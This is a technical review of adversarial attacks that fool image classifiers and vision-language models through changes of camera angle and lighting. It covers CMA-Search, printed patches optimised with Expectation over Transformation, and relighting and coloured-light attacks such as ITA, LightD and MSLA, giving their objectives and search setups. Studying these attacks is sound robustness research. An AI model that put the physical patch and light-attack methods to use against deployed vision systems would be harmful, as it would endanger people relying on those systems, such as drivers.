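One way to compare camera and lamp changes is to match them by how much they alter the picture. For each starting scene, an experimenter would find camera movements and lamp changes that produce the same image difference, then compare the classifier's errors. The result depends on how the experimenter measures that difference. Average pixel change is a poor measure because merely dimming the lamps gives a high value. Similarity scores computed from a neural network's features tend to agree better with human judgement. But that network may have the same weaknesses as the classifier, and would then understate or overstate the size of a harmful change.

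Matching camera and light changes by how difficult they are for people avoids this problem, but it requires a human experiment. Suppose that moving the camera by 20° and moving a lamp from the left to the right each make people 5 points less accurate. The two changes then count as equally severe, and a network that loses 30 points to one and 10 to the other has a weakness that people don't share. The pictures would have to be hard enough for people to make some errors. Showing each picture very briefly would achieve this, as it did in Ollikka and colleagues' test.

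On any scale, a curve would be more informative than a single attack rate. Plotting the share of successful searches against the largest change allowed, and against the number of renders, would show whether camera searches succeed more often than light searches at every limit or only at the limits the team chose.

Neither search changed the camera and the lamps together, so the experiment can't measure their interaction. It is also unclear how much the failures overlap. If the two searches started from the same pictures and the failures were independent, ResNet-18 would withstand both searches on 17% of them (0.29 × 0.58). If every picture it misclassified under new light was also misclassified from a new view, the figure would be 29%.

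The same renderer could test how camera and lamp changes interact, using four pictures per scene. An experimenter would start with a picture that the classifier labels correctly but that each search had found a way to make it mislabel. The scene would then be rendered with half of the camera change, with half of the lamp change, and with both halves together. Half-steps are useful because many of them should leave the answer correct. Comparing the log odds of the correct label across the four pictures would show whether a slightly harmful view makes a slightly harmful light worse. Log odds are used because, unlike accuracy, they have no lower limit.

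### Photographs, where only the camera could move

Madan and colleagues also applied CMA-Search to ImageNet photographs, attacking OpenAI's CLIP and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. A photograph has no camera settings to change, so they used a view-synthesis model, a network that estimates how the scene would look from a slightly different position. It splits the photograph into partly transparent layers at different depths and shifts them relative to each other.

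The model's only inputs are the camera's offsets along three axes, so it can't turn the camera or change the field of view. It also can't change the light, because its layers, like ViewFool's NeRFs, store colours that already include the original illumination. For pretrained classifiers, the part of the work closest to ordinary use therefore has results on viewpoint but not on light. ITA, a later attack on vision-language models, relights photographs instead.

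The team published examples but no attack rate. In these examples, labels change between similar categories, from "macaque" to "baboon" or from "tractor" to "lawn mower". The team left out the blurry pictures that the view-synthesis model sometimes produced, but subtler flaws could remain and cause some of the errors. The team also says it can't be sure that the synthesised pictures belong to ImageNet's distribution. ViewFool addressed the same doubt about flawed pictures by filming real objects.

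The 2025 version reports that the findings extend to Co3D, the object videos on which Abbas and Deny had measured only a small average loss. *Common Objects in 3D* (2021) introduced the dataset, which has 1.5 million images of almost 19,000 objects in 50 categories, with a known camera position for each image. Its frames are real photographs, so using neighbouring frames as the new views avoids synthesis flaws. The small average loss is compatible with many successful searches, because a search needs to find only one misclassified view near each correctly classified one. But the light on each object is fixed, so Co3D can't provide the missing test of lighting either.

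### Errors near the true class boundaries

Madan and colleagues favour the "ground-truth boundary" theory of why networks fail on images from their own training distribution. In this theory, the errors lie close to the boundaries between true categories. When the data have many dimensions, a random training set contains few points near those boundaries, so the network has little information for learning exactly where they are.

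They tested this on artificial data with two classes. Each point was a list of N numbers, all drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 for one class and from 20 to 40 for the other. The networks they attacked classified nearly all random test points correctly (over 99% in most settings). Yet CMA-Search, now allowed 1,500 rounds, found errors inside the permitted ranges, even when N was only five. Networks became robust only with extremely large training sets, and the size required grew exponentially with N. Adding the misclassified points to the training data didn't eliminate the errors.

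Suppose a network has learned to assign a point to the second class when its coordinates average more than 5. A safer threshold would be 15, in the middle of the gap between the classes. With N = 5, about one random point in 40 from the first class has an average above 5, so an ordinary test would expose the mistake. With N = 20, only a few points in 100,000 do, so test accuracy looks perfect. A search can still find the mistake by starting from any point in the first class and raising its coordinates until the network fails.

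This is a convincing account of how a search can succeed where random testing finds nothing, but it applies less well to the rendered objects. Random testing finds many errors there, with the networks wrong on 18% to 42% of scenes, so an ordinary shortage of training or capacity could explain the same attack rates. Moving a camera also never turns a chair into a table, so the scene settings contain no true boundary between classes. Such a boundary can exist only among the pictures, where a chair from one side may resemble a table from another, and the team acknowledge that it is hard to define for images.

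Asking people to name the pictures that CMA-Search finds would help here too. If they hesitate, the pictures probably do lie near a boundary, but then the errors are partly due to the pictures themselves, and even an ideal classifier would make them. If they answer at once, the errors can't be caused by nearness to a boundary that matters to human vision.

Madan and colleagues also looked for regions of camera settings where errors cluster, such as upside-down views, and found no clear pattern. ViewFool, in contrast, found broad regions of failure in networks trained on photographs. The difference fits the idea that uniform coverage in training removes the worst angles. But Madan and colleagues plotted each group of settings separately, so errors that depend on a combination, such as a chair seen from behind with its only lamp on the far side, would be scattered across every plot and show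 no pattern.

One of the published examples, the 12° case, may lie outside the training distribution. The first coordinate of the camera's aim moved from 0.38 to 0.97, but the printed sampling rule limits the aim to 0.3 times the camera's coordinates, which is about 0.29 here. If the limit refers to the camera's distance instead, it is 0.55. The starting value also exceeds the stricter limit, so the printed rule may not match the code exactly.

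The theory doesn't explain why the camera search did better than the light search, since both used the same scenes and networks. The reason may be that changing the view can make a chair's outline resemble a table's, while changing the light doesn't alter the outline. To test this with the renders, an experimenter could find the training pictures with the most similar outlines to each harmful view and check whether they mostly belong to the category the network wrongly chose.

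## Whether pixel and texture attacks survive a change of light or viewpoint

CMA-Search looks for a camera position or lamp setting that causes an error. Pixel and texture attacks instead alter the picture or the object's surface, and they have to keep working under whatever light and angle the camera later records. In early experiments, patterns computed for a single image often failed after a small change of distance or angle, but still worked after moderate changes of brightness.

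### Patterns computed for a single picture

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that a change to the image undoes. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, altering no pixel by more than 16 of 255 levels. Changing the brightness or contrast digitally undid fewer than 5% of the attacks from two of their methods and fewer than 20% of those from a third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks from the subtler methods.

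Changing an image's brightness does little harm to an attack pattern until the pixel values clip, because it scales the picture and the pattern together. Suppose a pattern raises a pixel from 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale that ends at 1. Brightening by half gives 0.825 and 0.90, so the difference survives. Doubling pushes both values past 1, so the file stores 1 for each and the difference disappears at that pixel.

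Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, give an example that fits this account. Their pattern made ResNet-50 label a Labrador "tennis ball" with 76% confidence. The label stayed the same when they raised the exposure by 50%, but changed to "golden retriever" at 100%. They call this a return to the original class, though the original label was "Labrador retriever". Rotating the picture by one degree restored the Labrador label. This example uses one photograph, brightened in software, so it illustrates a threshold but doesn't establish where the threshold usually lies.

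Distance also matters. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed stop signs with and without adversarial patterns and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The table gives their destruction rates. The counts in brackets assume that each percentage is a share of the clean prints recognised at the same distance, because that base gives whole numbers of signs.

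| Pattern computed against | Method | Undone at 0.5 m | Undone at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | One step | 78% (51 of 65) | 82% (23 of 28) |
| Object detector | Iterative | 32% (21 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Object detector | L-BFGS | 51% (33 of 65) | 93% (26 of 28) |
| Sign classifier | One step | 70% (14 of 20) | 22% (2 of 9) |
| Sign classifier | Iterative | 60% (12 of 20) | 67% (6 of 9) |
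| Sign classifier | L-BFGS | 90% (18 of 20) | 100% (9 of 9) |

Most of the patterns worked less well from farther away, where the camera can't resolve fine detail. The one-step pattern against the classifier worked better at 1.5 metres, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because it was coarser. A pattern may have a distance at which it works best, but the evidence comes from only nine signs. According to the notes to the results, the detector judged all the prints, so the lower half of the table may not measure a classifier's errors.

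The team then attached larger prints, still smaller than a full-size sign, to a real stop sign and drove a car towards it. The detector rarely got an altered sign wrong, and in one run it reported a "sports ball" in two frames and the stop sign in all the others. They did not test the effect of lighting, and they tested the effect of angle on only one poster. They concluded that such attacks might pose little danger to a moving car, but asked whether someone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

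### Averaging over views and lights

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that question with a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Instead of one image, it considers a whole distribution T of conditions, such as random poses and brightness levels. For an object with surface texture x, it looks for the altered texture x′ that maximises

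E_{t∼T}[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂].

Here t(x′) is the picture the classifier receives under condition t, and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible change by measuring how far the altered picture is from the original in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches the difference people see.

The logarithm heavily penalises rare failures. Suppose one texture gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 under every condition, while another gives it 0.99 under nine conditions out of ten and 0.001 under the tenth. Their average probabilities are almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.89, but their average logarithms are −0.11 and −0.70, so the objective strongly favours the first texture, which works under every condition.

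The team computed patterns for flat pictures, for rendered objects and for objects that they then 3D-printed. Their appendix lists these ranges, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Flat pictures | Rendered objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±22.5° | any | any |
| Distance or size | 0.9 to 1.4 times the size | 2.5 to 3.0 units away | 2.5 to 3.0 units away |
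| Brightness, added | ±0.05 | none listed | ±0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | none listed | none listed | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | none listed | none listed | ±0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | none listed | none listed | 0.7 to 1.3 |

According to the main text, lighting also varied for the rendered objects, but the list has no lighting entry for them. Their results may cover only changes in pose.

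All the patterns were designed to fool Inception-v3. On 1,000 flat pictures, the network gave the attacker's target label in 96.4% of random conditions. The rendered test used ten objects, with 20 target labels for each. The network gave the target label in 83.4% of random poses and the correct label in 1.1%. With the original textures, it gave the correct label 68.8% of the time. That is far above the 3% that Alcorn and colleagues found for the same network on a typical object, probably in part because the distance hardly varied in the rendered test.

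The printed objects were a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso". Athalye and colleagues photographed each one 100 times from many sides:

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network correctly classified unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the patterns caused these errors. Two objects are enough to prove that such patterns exist, but not to estimate how often the method succeeds on printed objects.

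The lighting model brightened, dimmed or tinted the whole picture evenly, so it left out shadows and the direction of the lamp. It multiplied each colour channel by at least 0.7, whereas pure red light would reduce the green and blue channels to zero. The team published three photographs of the turtle in very different light, all of which the classifier labelled "rifle", but did not report a success rate for any particular light.

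### What a single average hides

EOT draws a new pose and a new light for each sample, so a pattern scores well only if it copes with both. The published success rate then averages over the same mixture. In this invented example, three patterns with quite different weaknesses have the same average:

| Pattern | Usual light, front | Usual light, side | Harsh light, front | Harsh light, side | Average |
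|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 80% |

Pattern A is sensitive to changes in light, and Pattern B to changes in pose. Pattern C withstands either change alone but mostly fails when both occur, an interaction of −80 points. The 80% figure alone doesn't distinguish the three patterns.

Existing methods are enough to separate the effects of lighting and pose. A program that picks random poses and lights can record each choice, so the outcomes could be sorted by brightness and angle. Athalye and colleagues also observe that an attack generally needs a more visible pattern to work across a wider range of conditions. An experimenter could therefore compare how visible the pattern must be to reach an 80% success rate when only the light varies and when only the pose varies. The result would still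 depend on the ranges chosen.

### Success by angle and distance

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, report attack success separately by angle and distance for a vision transformer, a current type of classifier. They printed adversarial patches, each designed to produce a particular wrong label, and attached them to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They then took about 300 photographs of each scene.

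| Distance | Within 15° of head-on | 15° to 45° | Beyond 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

At close range, the patches almost never worked from a steep angle. The 66.9% in the middle row does not fit that trend, possibly because the cells combine different mixes of the seven objects and a few easily attacked objects could dominate a cell.

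The same study shows that a common shortcut, warping a picture of the patch and pasting it into a photograph, can overestimate the attack's success. It predicted a 59.9% success rate in the close, steep views, where the real patches had a rate of 0.2%. Yuan and Zhang's method, which rebuilds the scene in 3D from photographs and fixes the patch to the surface, predicted 0.0% for those views but overestimated success beyond 3 metres.

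They then used reconstructed scenes to test which parts of EOT matter. Patches computed for one view almost never worked from other views, which confirms that the early findings hold for newer networks. Averaging over geometric changes alone worked nearly as well across viewing angles as averaging over all the changes. Averaging over blur and noise, or over camera resolution, barely helped.

These experiments do not show whether preparing a patch for changes of light helps, because the light in the rebuilt scenes never changed. The full version of EOT included changes of brightness and colour, but no version included only those. Yuan and Zhang list lighting and shadows among the factors they left out.

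Some patterns still fool a classifier when viewed at steep angles. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that printed patterns along the edges of traffic signs succeed close to 80% of the time when the attacker has full access to the classifier, and that the rate is similar across the viewing angles tested. That classifier handles only traffic signs, so the result may not apply to networks with a thousand categories.

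### Success by light level and colour

The best measurements of how light affects these attacks come from object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, placed a printed patch in a small indoor scene and changed one factor at a time. They varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux and kept the camera's exposure time fixed. The patch kept working in dim light. In bright light, once the image began to clip, the detector did as well as it did without the patch. The patch also kept working when they tilted it by up to about 40° sideways or up and down.

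The team then added a lamp that could take any hue. The patch failed between about 200° and 300° on the colour wheel, roughly blue to magenta. Without the patch, the detector performed steadily under every hue, so the light alone was not disrupting it. They suggest that the detector's training photographs contain few red and violet scenes. Blue light also removes the red and green parts of a printed pattern, but that can't be the whole explanation, because red light removes just as much and the patch still worked under it.

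Recolouring a photograph in software did not reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp well. Schack and colleagues matched the digital colour change as closely as they could to a photograph taken under the lamp, but the detector's precision score was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 with the software recolouring. A lower score means a stronger attack, so the software test made the patch look much more robust than it was.

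*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) varies both light and viewpoint in one set of photographs, with 30 printed patches, five light levels, three distances and angles from −90° to 90°. The attacks weakened as the light grew brighter, and defences against them did worst within 30° of head-on. But the set has only 540 photographs, or 18 per patch if they are evenly divided. Combining five light levels with three distances and just two angles would take 30 photographs per patch, so the set can't contain every combination for every patch.

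The colour of the light can reverse a pattern's effect. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch that is designed to switch between effects and misleads a network for estimating distance. The network estimated that a car was farther away under red light and closer under green light.

### Changing light and pose together

The closest thing to a joint test is in face recognition. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) rendered faces wearing adversarial glasses and measured how often a recognition network accepted the wearer as someone else. It varied pitch and yaw by up to 15° each way, moved the shading from left to right, and combined all three changes. The last column below multiplies the three separate rates, assuming the glasses always work when nothing changes.

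| Method | Pitch | Yaw | Light | All three | All three, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, no averaging | 75.7% | 89.6% | 94.8% | 48.5% | 64.3% |
| EOT | 86.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 73.7% | 85.6% |
| Face3DAdv, averages over 3D views and lights | 94.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 84.1% | 94.2% |

Changing the light alone weakened the attacks little, while changing the pitch weakened them most. The combined changes defeated more attacks than expected from the rates for each change alone, by 10 to 16 percentage points. Light may not have contributed to this gap, because the combination also included both pitch and yaw, and turning the face both ways at once could explain all of it. Testing pitch and yaw together under constant light would show whether it does.

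No published experiment appears to test a printed or painted pattern under combinations of several lights and viewing angles and report how often it fools a pretrained object classifier in each. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used a suitable design, with 81 runs that combined different settings of ambient light, angle, distance and projector strength. But they computed a new projected pattern for every run and attacked a detector, so they did not test whether a fixed pattern keeps fooling a classifier when the light or angle changes.

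The missing measurement would use the same objects with and without a fixed pattern, under perhaps four lights and from five angles. Moving the camera instead of the object would keep the shading constant between angles. For each combination, the pattern's effect is

effect = share of wrong answers with the pattern − share without it.

Nichols and Jasper (2018) found in *Projecting Trouble* that plain white light from a projector often lowered a classifier's confidence about as much as a computed pattern of light did.

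Measuring the interaction between light and angle from these effects takes many objects. If the pattern works about half the time and the clean objects cause few errors, 40 objects would give the interaction a standard error of about 16 percentage points, too coarse to be useful. Using 200 objects would reduce it to about 7 points and require 8,000 photographs, far fewer than the 22 million in iLab-20M. Taking each photograph once with a fixed exposure and once with automatic exposure would also show how often bright light makes a pattern fail only because the camera clips it.

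## Relighting attacks on vision-language models

Madan and colleagues could search for harmful camera positions in ImageNet photographs but not for harmful lighting, because they had no way to change the light in an existing photograph. Generative relighting models can do this by taking a photograph and a description of new lighting, then redrawing the scene as it might look under that lighting.

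Since 2025, two teams have used relighting to attack vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. A third team added a small patch of coloured light to photographs instead. All three attacks seriously harmed the models' performance, but each could change a picture in ways that no lamp can, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from lighting.

### Spots of light and a model that redraws the scene

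Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, introduced the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA). It represents the light as a few round spots on the picture. Spot i has a centre (xᵢ, yᵢ), a strength Iᵢ and a radius rᵢ, and it contributes

Fᵢ(z) = Iᵢ exp(−‖z − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / 2rᵢ²)

at pixel z. The total light is the sum over all the spots. A spot with a strength of 0.8 and a radius of 30 pixels contributes 0.8 at its centre, 0.49 at 30 pixels from the centre and 0.11 at 60. The main experiments used three spots, which gives the search 12 numbers to set.

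The spots have no depth, so the light map treats a mug and the wall behind it alike. They are also small, with radii of 10 to 50 pixels. Three spots of the largest size cover less than 8% of a 640 × 480 pixel picture, counting the area within one radius of each center. The light map is mostly dark, so the relighting model has to infer the lighting in the rest of the scene.

The relighting model is IC-Light, a diffusion model. An encoder compresses the photograph and the light map. A network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the compressed inputs as a guide, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. This process redraws the whole picture, including the object the classifier has to identify.

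IC-Light's training encourages it to treat light as additive. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Light as Deception* that a blend of the pictures taken under each of two lamps should match the picture taken under both. *AD-Relight* (2026), which uses IC-Light to relight advertising banners, describes the model's responses to light as only approximately linear.

ITA searches for the spots that maximise

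−log p(correct label) − 0.1 × D − 0.01 × S.

D is LPIPS, a measure of visible change that compares the features a pretrained network computes for the original and the relit picture. S is positive when two spots are too close together. (The published formula has plus signs before both penalties, which would reward visible change and crowded spots. This is probably a slip, since the text describes both terms as constraints.)

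The LPIPS term mildly penalizes visible change but does not cap it. LPIPS scores normally lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty rarely exceeds 0.1. Lowering the probability of the correct label from 90% to 81% is enough to outweigh it.

The search uses CMA-ES, the method behind CMA-Search, with 20 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds, or as many as 4,000 relit versions of each photograph. The supplement to *When Lighting Deceives* reports that the search takes about 40 minutes per photograph on one graphics card.

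### Random spots against optimised ones

The team tested four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The photographs show 30 kinds of object, and the models chose among 80 labels. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Original | Random spots | Optimised spots | Share of the loss with random spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 51% |
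| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 50% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 62% |

Random spots produced about half the loss that optimised spots did for most of the models. Both kinds come from the same unusual range, so the random spots don't represent everyday lighting. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of a guided search, because the search tries thousands of lights on each photograph. Keeping the worst of 4,000 random lights would be a fairer baseline.

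The figures for optimised lights may understate how often a harmful light exists, because the last step of the printed algorithm draws a new light from the final distribution instead of keeping the most harmful one found during the search.

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be slightly more resilient, and EVA-CLIP, the largest, lost the least. But OpenAI CLIP and Meta-CLIP share the ViT-L/14 design, and OpenAI CLIP lost 26 points under random spots while Meta-CLIP lost 17. Size can't explain that difference, though training data might.

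The team then tested the relit pictures on models that write captions and answer questions. LLaVA-1.6, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model, answered 64% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 50% with random spots and 43% with optimised ones. This is only a partial test of transfer, because the team had optimised the spots against the same type of image encoder that LLaVA uses.

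### A language model proposes the light

LightD, the attack in *Light as Deception*, starts with a suggestion from GPT-4o. The language model looks at the photograph and names two colours and a direction. A small program turns these into a reference image L that fades from one colour to the other, and IC-Light relights the photograph I to match it:

L = G(start colour, end colour, direction, weight), R = M(L, I).

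The weight sets how much of the gradient the first colour fills. LightD then improves the attack in two steps, using gradients computed through IC-Light, which the ITA team had treated as non-differentiable. The first step adjusts the colours and the weight. The second adjusts the reference image pixel by pixel, by repeatedly applying

L ← L + α · sign(∇J),

where J is high when the victim model gives wrong text and the relit picture still resembles the original. CLIP measures that resemblance, so the check on naturalness comes from the family of models under attack.

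Yang and colleagues tested captioning and question answering but not zero-shot classification, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with ITA's. This table gives the share of questions two models answered correctly. SemanticAdv is an older attack that changes a picture's colours without relighting it.

| Questions | Model | Original | LightD | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | BLIP | 86.5% | 58.3% | 61.2% |
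| COCO | BLIP-2 | 56.8% | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| DAQUAR | BLIP | 24.2% | 11.7% | 12.2% |
| DAQUAR | BLIP-2 | 15.9% | 8.5% | 6.9% |

The two attacks are within 3 points of each other in every row, so on this task relighting adds little beyond a change of colour. LightD had a clearer lead in captioning, as measured by CIDEr, which scores how well a caption's wording agrees with human-written captions. On COCO photographs, LightD lowered the CLIPCap model's score from 1.09 to 0.21, while SemanticAdv lowered it to 0.46.

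GPT-4o contributed almost nothing to the strength of the attack. Against BLIP-2, captions scored 0.811 when GPT-4o chose the starting light and 0.829 when the program chose it at random. The team's prompt asked for colours that would make objects hard to tell apart and obscure detail, and suggested black as an option, but did not ask for the light to be plausible.

Most of the harm came from adjusting the reference image. BLIP-2's captions scored 1.330 on the original photographs and 0.811 after the full attack. Adjusting only the colours and weight lowered the score to 1.136, which is 37% of the full drop, while adjusting only the reference image lowered it to 0.868, or 89% of the drop. The reference image can contain fine patterns that no two-colour light would produce, so LightD is partly a pixel attack that passes through a relighting model.

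### A coloured triangle

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents MSLA, an attack that adds one half-transparent coloured triangle to the photograph instead of using a relighting model. Nine numbers define the triangle: the centre and radius of a circle, three angles that place the corners on the circle, and the amounts of red, green and blue. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture.

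A genetic algorithm searches for the most harmful triangle. It keeps a population of 50 candidates, recombines the best ones and makes random changes, for up to 200 generations. It minimises

log p(correct label) − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's answers over the labels.

The test used the same 300 photographs and 80 labels as ITA. The third column of results comes from a simpler version of the search that minimises only the probability of the correct label.

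| Model | Original | ITA | Triangle, simpler search | Triangle, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 44% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 40% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 53% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 16% | 11% |

Changing the search formula lowered accuracy by 5 to 17 points with the same range of triangles, so an attack's effect can depend that much on how well the program searches. Zhao and colleagues don't report accuracy for random triangles, so it is unknown how much an arbitrary triangle lowers it.

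The models also rank differently under the two attacks, which a single score for "robustness to lighting" would hide. OpenCLIP has the lowest accuracy under ITA but the second highest under the triangle attack, which suggests that the attacks exploit different weaknesses.

### Why the triangle resembles a sticker

A half-transparent overlay does not behave like light because it replaces part of the surface's colour, whereas a lamp adds light that the surface then reflects. This example compares an equal mix of the picture and the triangle, as is usual for a half-transparent overlay, with a red lamp as bright as the white room light. The values are proportional to light, with a maximum of 1.

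| Surface | Before | Under a half-transparent red triangle | With a red lamp added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.525, 0.025, 0.025) | (0.10, 0.05, 0.05) |
| White | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.95, 0.45, 0.45) | (1, 0.9, 0.9) |

The triangle turns black rubber bright red, which no ordinary lamp could do without overexposing the rest of the scene. It also halves the green and blue values of a white surface, whereas extra light never makes a pixel darker unless the camera changes its exposure.

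In some of the published mistakes, the models may have named the coloured triangle instead of the object behind it. Meta-CLIP labelled a bed "kite", and captioning models described a swan as a kite and a tyre as a pink umbrella. Kites and umbrellas are both among COCO's 80 object categories. Counting how often each wrong label appears, and classifying the same triangle on a blank wall, would show how common this error is.

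Zhao and colleagues also projected coloured light onto real objects and filmed them for a few seconds at a time. Classifiers mislabelled some frames, and question-answering models made errors such as mistaking a backpack for a vase. This is good evidence that real light can cause such errors. But they present selected successes and give no error rate over a fixed set of objects, so how often the errors occur is unknown.

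The models also ranked differently under real light. OpenAI CLIP, which the digital triangle had affected most, was among the less affected models in the filmed tests, while EVA-CLIP, the most resistant to the digital triangle, was among the more affected. The digital results therefore predict poorly which model is most robust to a real patch of light.

### What relighting does to the object

A relighting model can blur a handle or repaint a label while it changes the shading, and an attack counts the resulting error as a failure under new light. ITA's results give some reason to suspect that this happens. ITA also tests an attack that adds an optimised shadow to the picture without redrawing the rest. Random relighting lowered accuracy at least as much as the shadow attack for every model. OpenCLIP's accuracy, for example, fell to 71% under random relighting and 84% under the shadow attack.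 Either the random lighting is very harsh or the redrawing itself lowers accuracy.

GPT-4o's naturalness ratings of the same pictures show the same pattern. On a four-point scale, the original photographs scored 3.65, random relighting 2.24 to 2.56 and optimised relighting 2.11 to 2.17. Random relighting, before any optimisation, accounts for 71% to 94% of the total decline, depending on the model.

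Other researchers have found faults in IC-Light's output, though all of them were promoting their own methods. In a test on faces photographed under known lights, *3DPR* (2025) found that IC-Light had trouble reproducing highlights and cast shadows, especially under a few strongly directional lamps. ITA's small spots may well cause similar trouble. *DreamLight* (2025) reports excessive colour variation, and *AD-Relight* found that relighting models tend to copy the colour of the floor onto a banner lying on it. If relighting turns a yellow banana brown, the image tests a classifier on a new surface colour as well as new lighting.

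Automatic naturalness scores can't show whether the images are faithful. LightD uses NIQE, which estimates image quality without comparing the image to the original. The attacked images for CLIPCap scored better than the unaltered photographs (8.65 against 9.53, where lower is better), so NIQE evidently doesn't measure whether the lighting is realistic.

Vision-language models are also unreliable judges of light. For *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 pairs of photographs of indoor scenes, with a lamp off in one and on in the other. They had image-editing models switch the lamp on in the "off" photograph, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 whether the edited picture or the real "on" photograph had more realistic light. When the edit came from Flux 2 Max, the two models chose the real photograph only 25% and 28% of the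 time. ITA's ratings came from the older GPT-4o, so a difference of a few tenths between two attacks means little.

### Separating new light from a new picture

People could label the relit pictures using the same list of 80 objects. If they also fail to recognise a dog, the attack has hidden or altered it, and the classifier's error isn't evidence of a weakness specific to the classifier. Four sets of 300 pictures with five answers per picture would need 6,000 answers, a modest number for an online study. Labels alone wouldn't rule out subtler damage, since people may recognise a dog whose fur has an unnatural texture that misleads a network.

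Relighting each photograph in IC-Light with an even white reference light, then classifying the result, would measure how much redrawing alone lowers accuracy. Under random spots, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by 26 points, to about 71%. If its accuracy were 95% after neutral relighting, the spots would account for 24 of those points, but if it were 75%, they would account for only 4. Repeating each relighting with different random noise would also show whether an error comes from the light or from the noise used in a single redrawing.

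Neutral relighting has a blind spot, because a search can seek out the particular lights that make IC-Light damage an object. A check on the attacked pictures themselves is possible with the ratio images that Küchler and colleagues use. Dividing the relit picture by the original cancels the reflectance ρ of a matt surface:

(ρ × new light) / (ρ × old light) = new light / old light.

The experimenter first has to undo the compression of the stored pixel values and leave out clipped, very dark or glossy areas. The ratio should then show shadows and shading but no printed letters, stripes or wood grain. If a stop sign's lettering is visible in it, the model has repainted the sign.

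The most direct control is the same light for real. An experimenter would photograph a labelled object under a reference lamp and again under a new one, ask the relighting model to turn the first picture into the second, and classify both versions:

harm from relighting errors = accuracy on the real photographs − accuracy on the generated ones.

ITA's flat spots have no exact counterpart in a room, so the test would have to start with lamp positions and describe them to the relighting model. Küchler and colleagues' pairs are a good template, although they did not test IC-Light. The best editors they tested matched the real lamp closely, with larger errors in areas that received less of its light. For MSLA, the corresponding test would project the same triangle onto the same objects, along with random triangles of equal size and brightness.

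Similar checks on viewpoint attacks leave the answer uncertain. Most of the errors ViewFool caused persisted without the reconstruction, but only about half of those AdvDreamer caused persisted in footage of the real objects.

Light can do great harm without a relighting model. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) added a spotlight to simulated scenes in which a small vision-language model controls a robot arm. The simulator computed the light, including shadows and reflections, and the search could adjust the lamp's colour, strength, height and beam width.

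| Set of tasks | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Long tasks | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

Random spotlights caused most of the failures here as well. But the rates measure task completion, and an arm can miss a bowl that the model has recognised. The model also learned its movements from simulated scenes with steady lighting, so its training data included far less unusual lighting than CLIP's web photographs.

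### One view of each object

ITA, LightD and MSLA all keep the camera and object still, so they separate the effects of light and pose more cleanly than a turntable does, except where the relighting model changes the object's shape. But they don't test how light and pose interact. A light that fools OpenCLIP from the front may be harmless from the side, as Liu, Tao and colleagues found for rendered objects in 2018.

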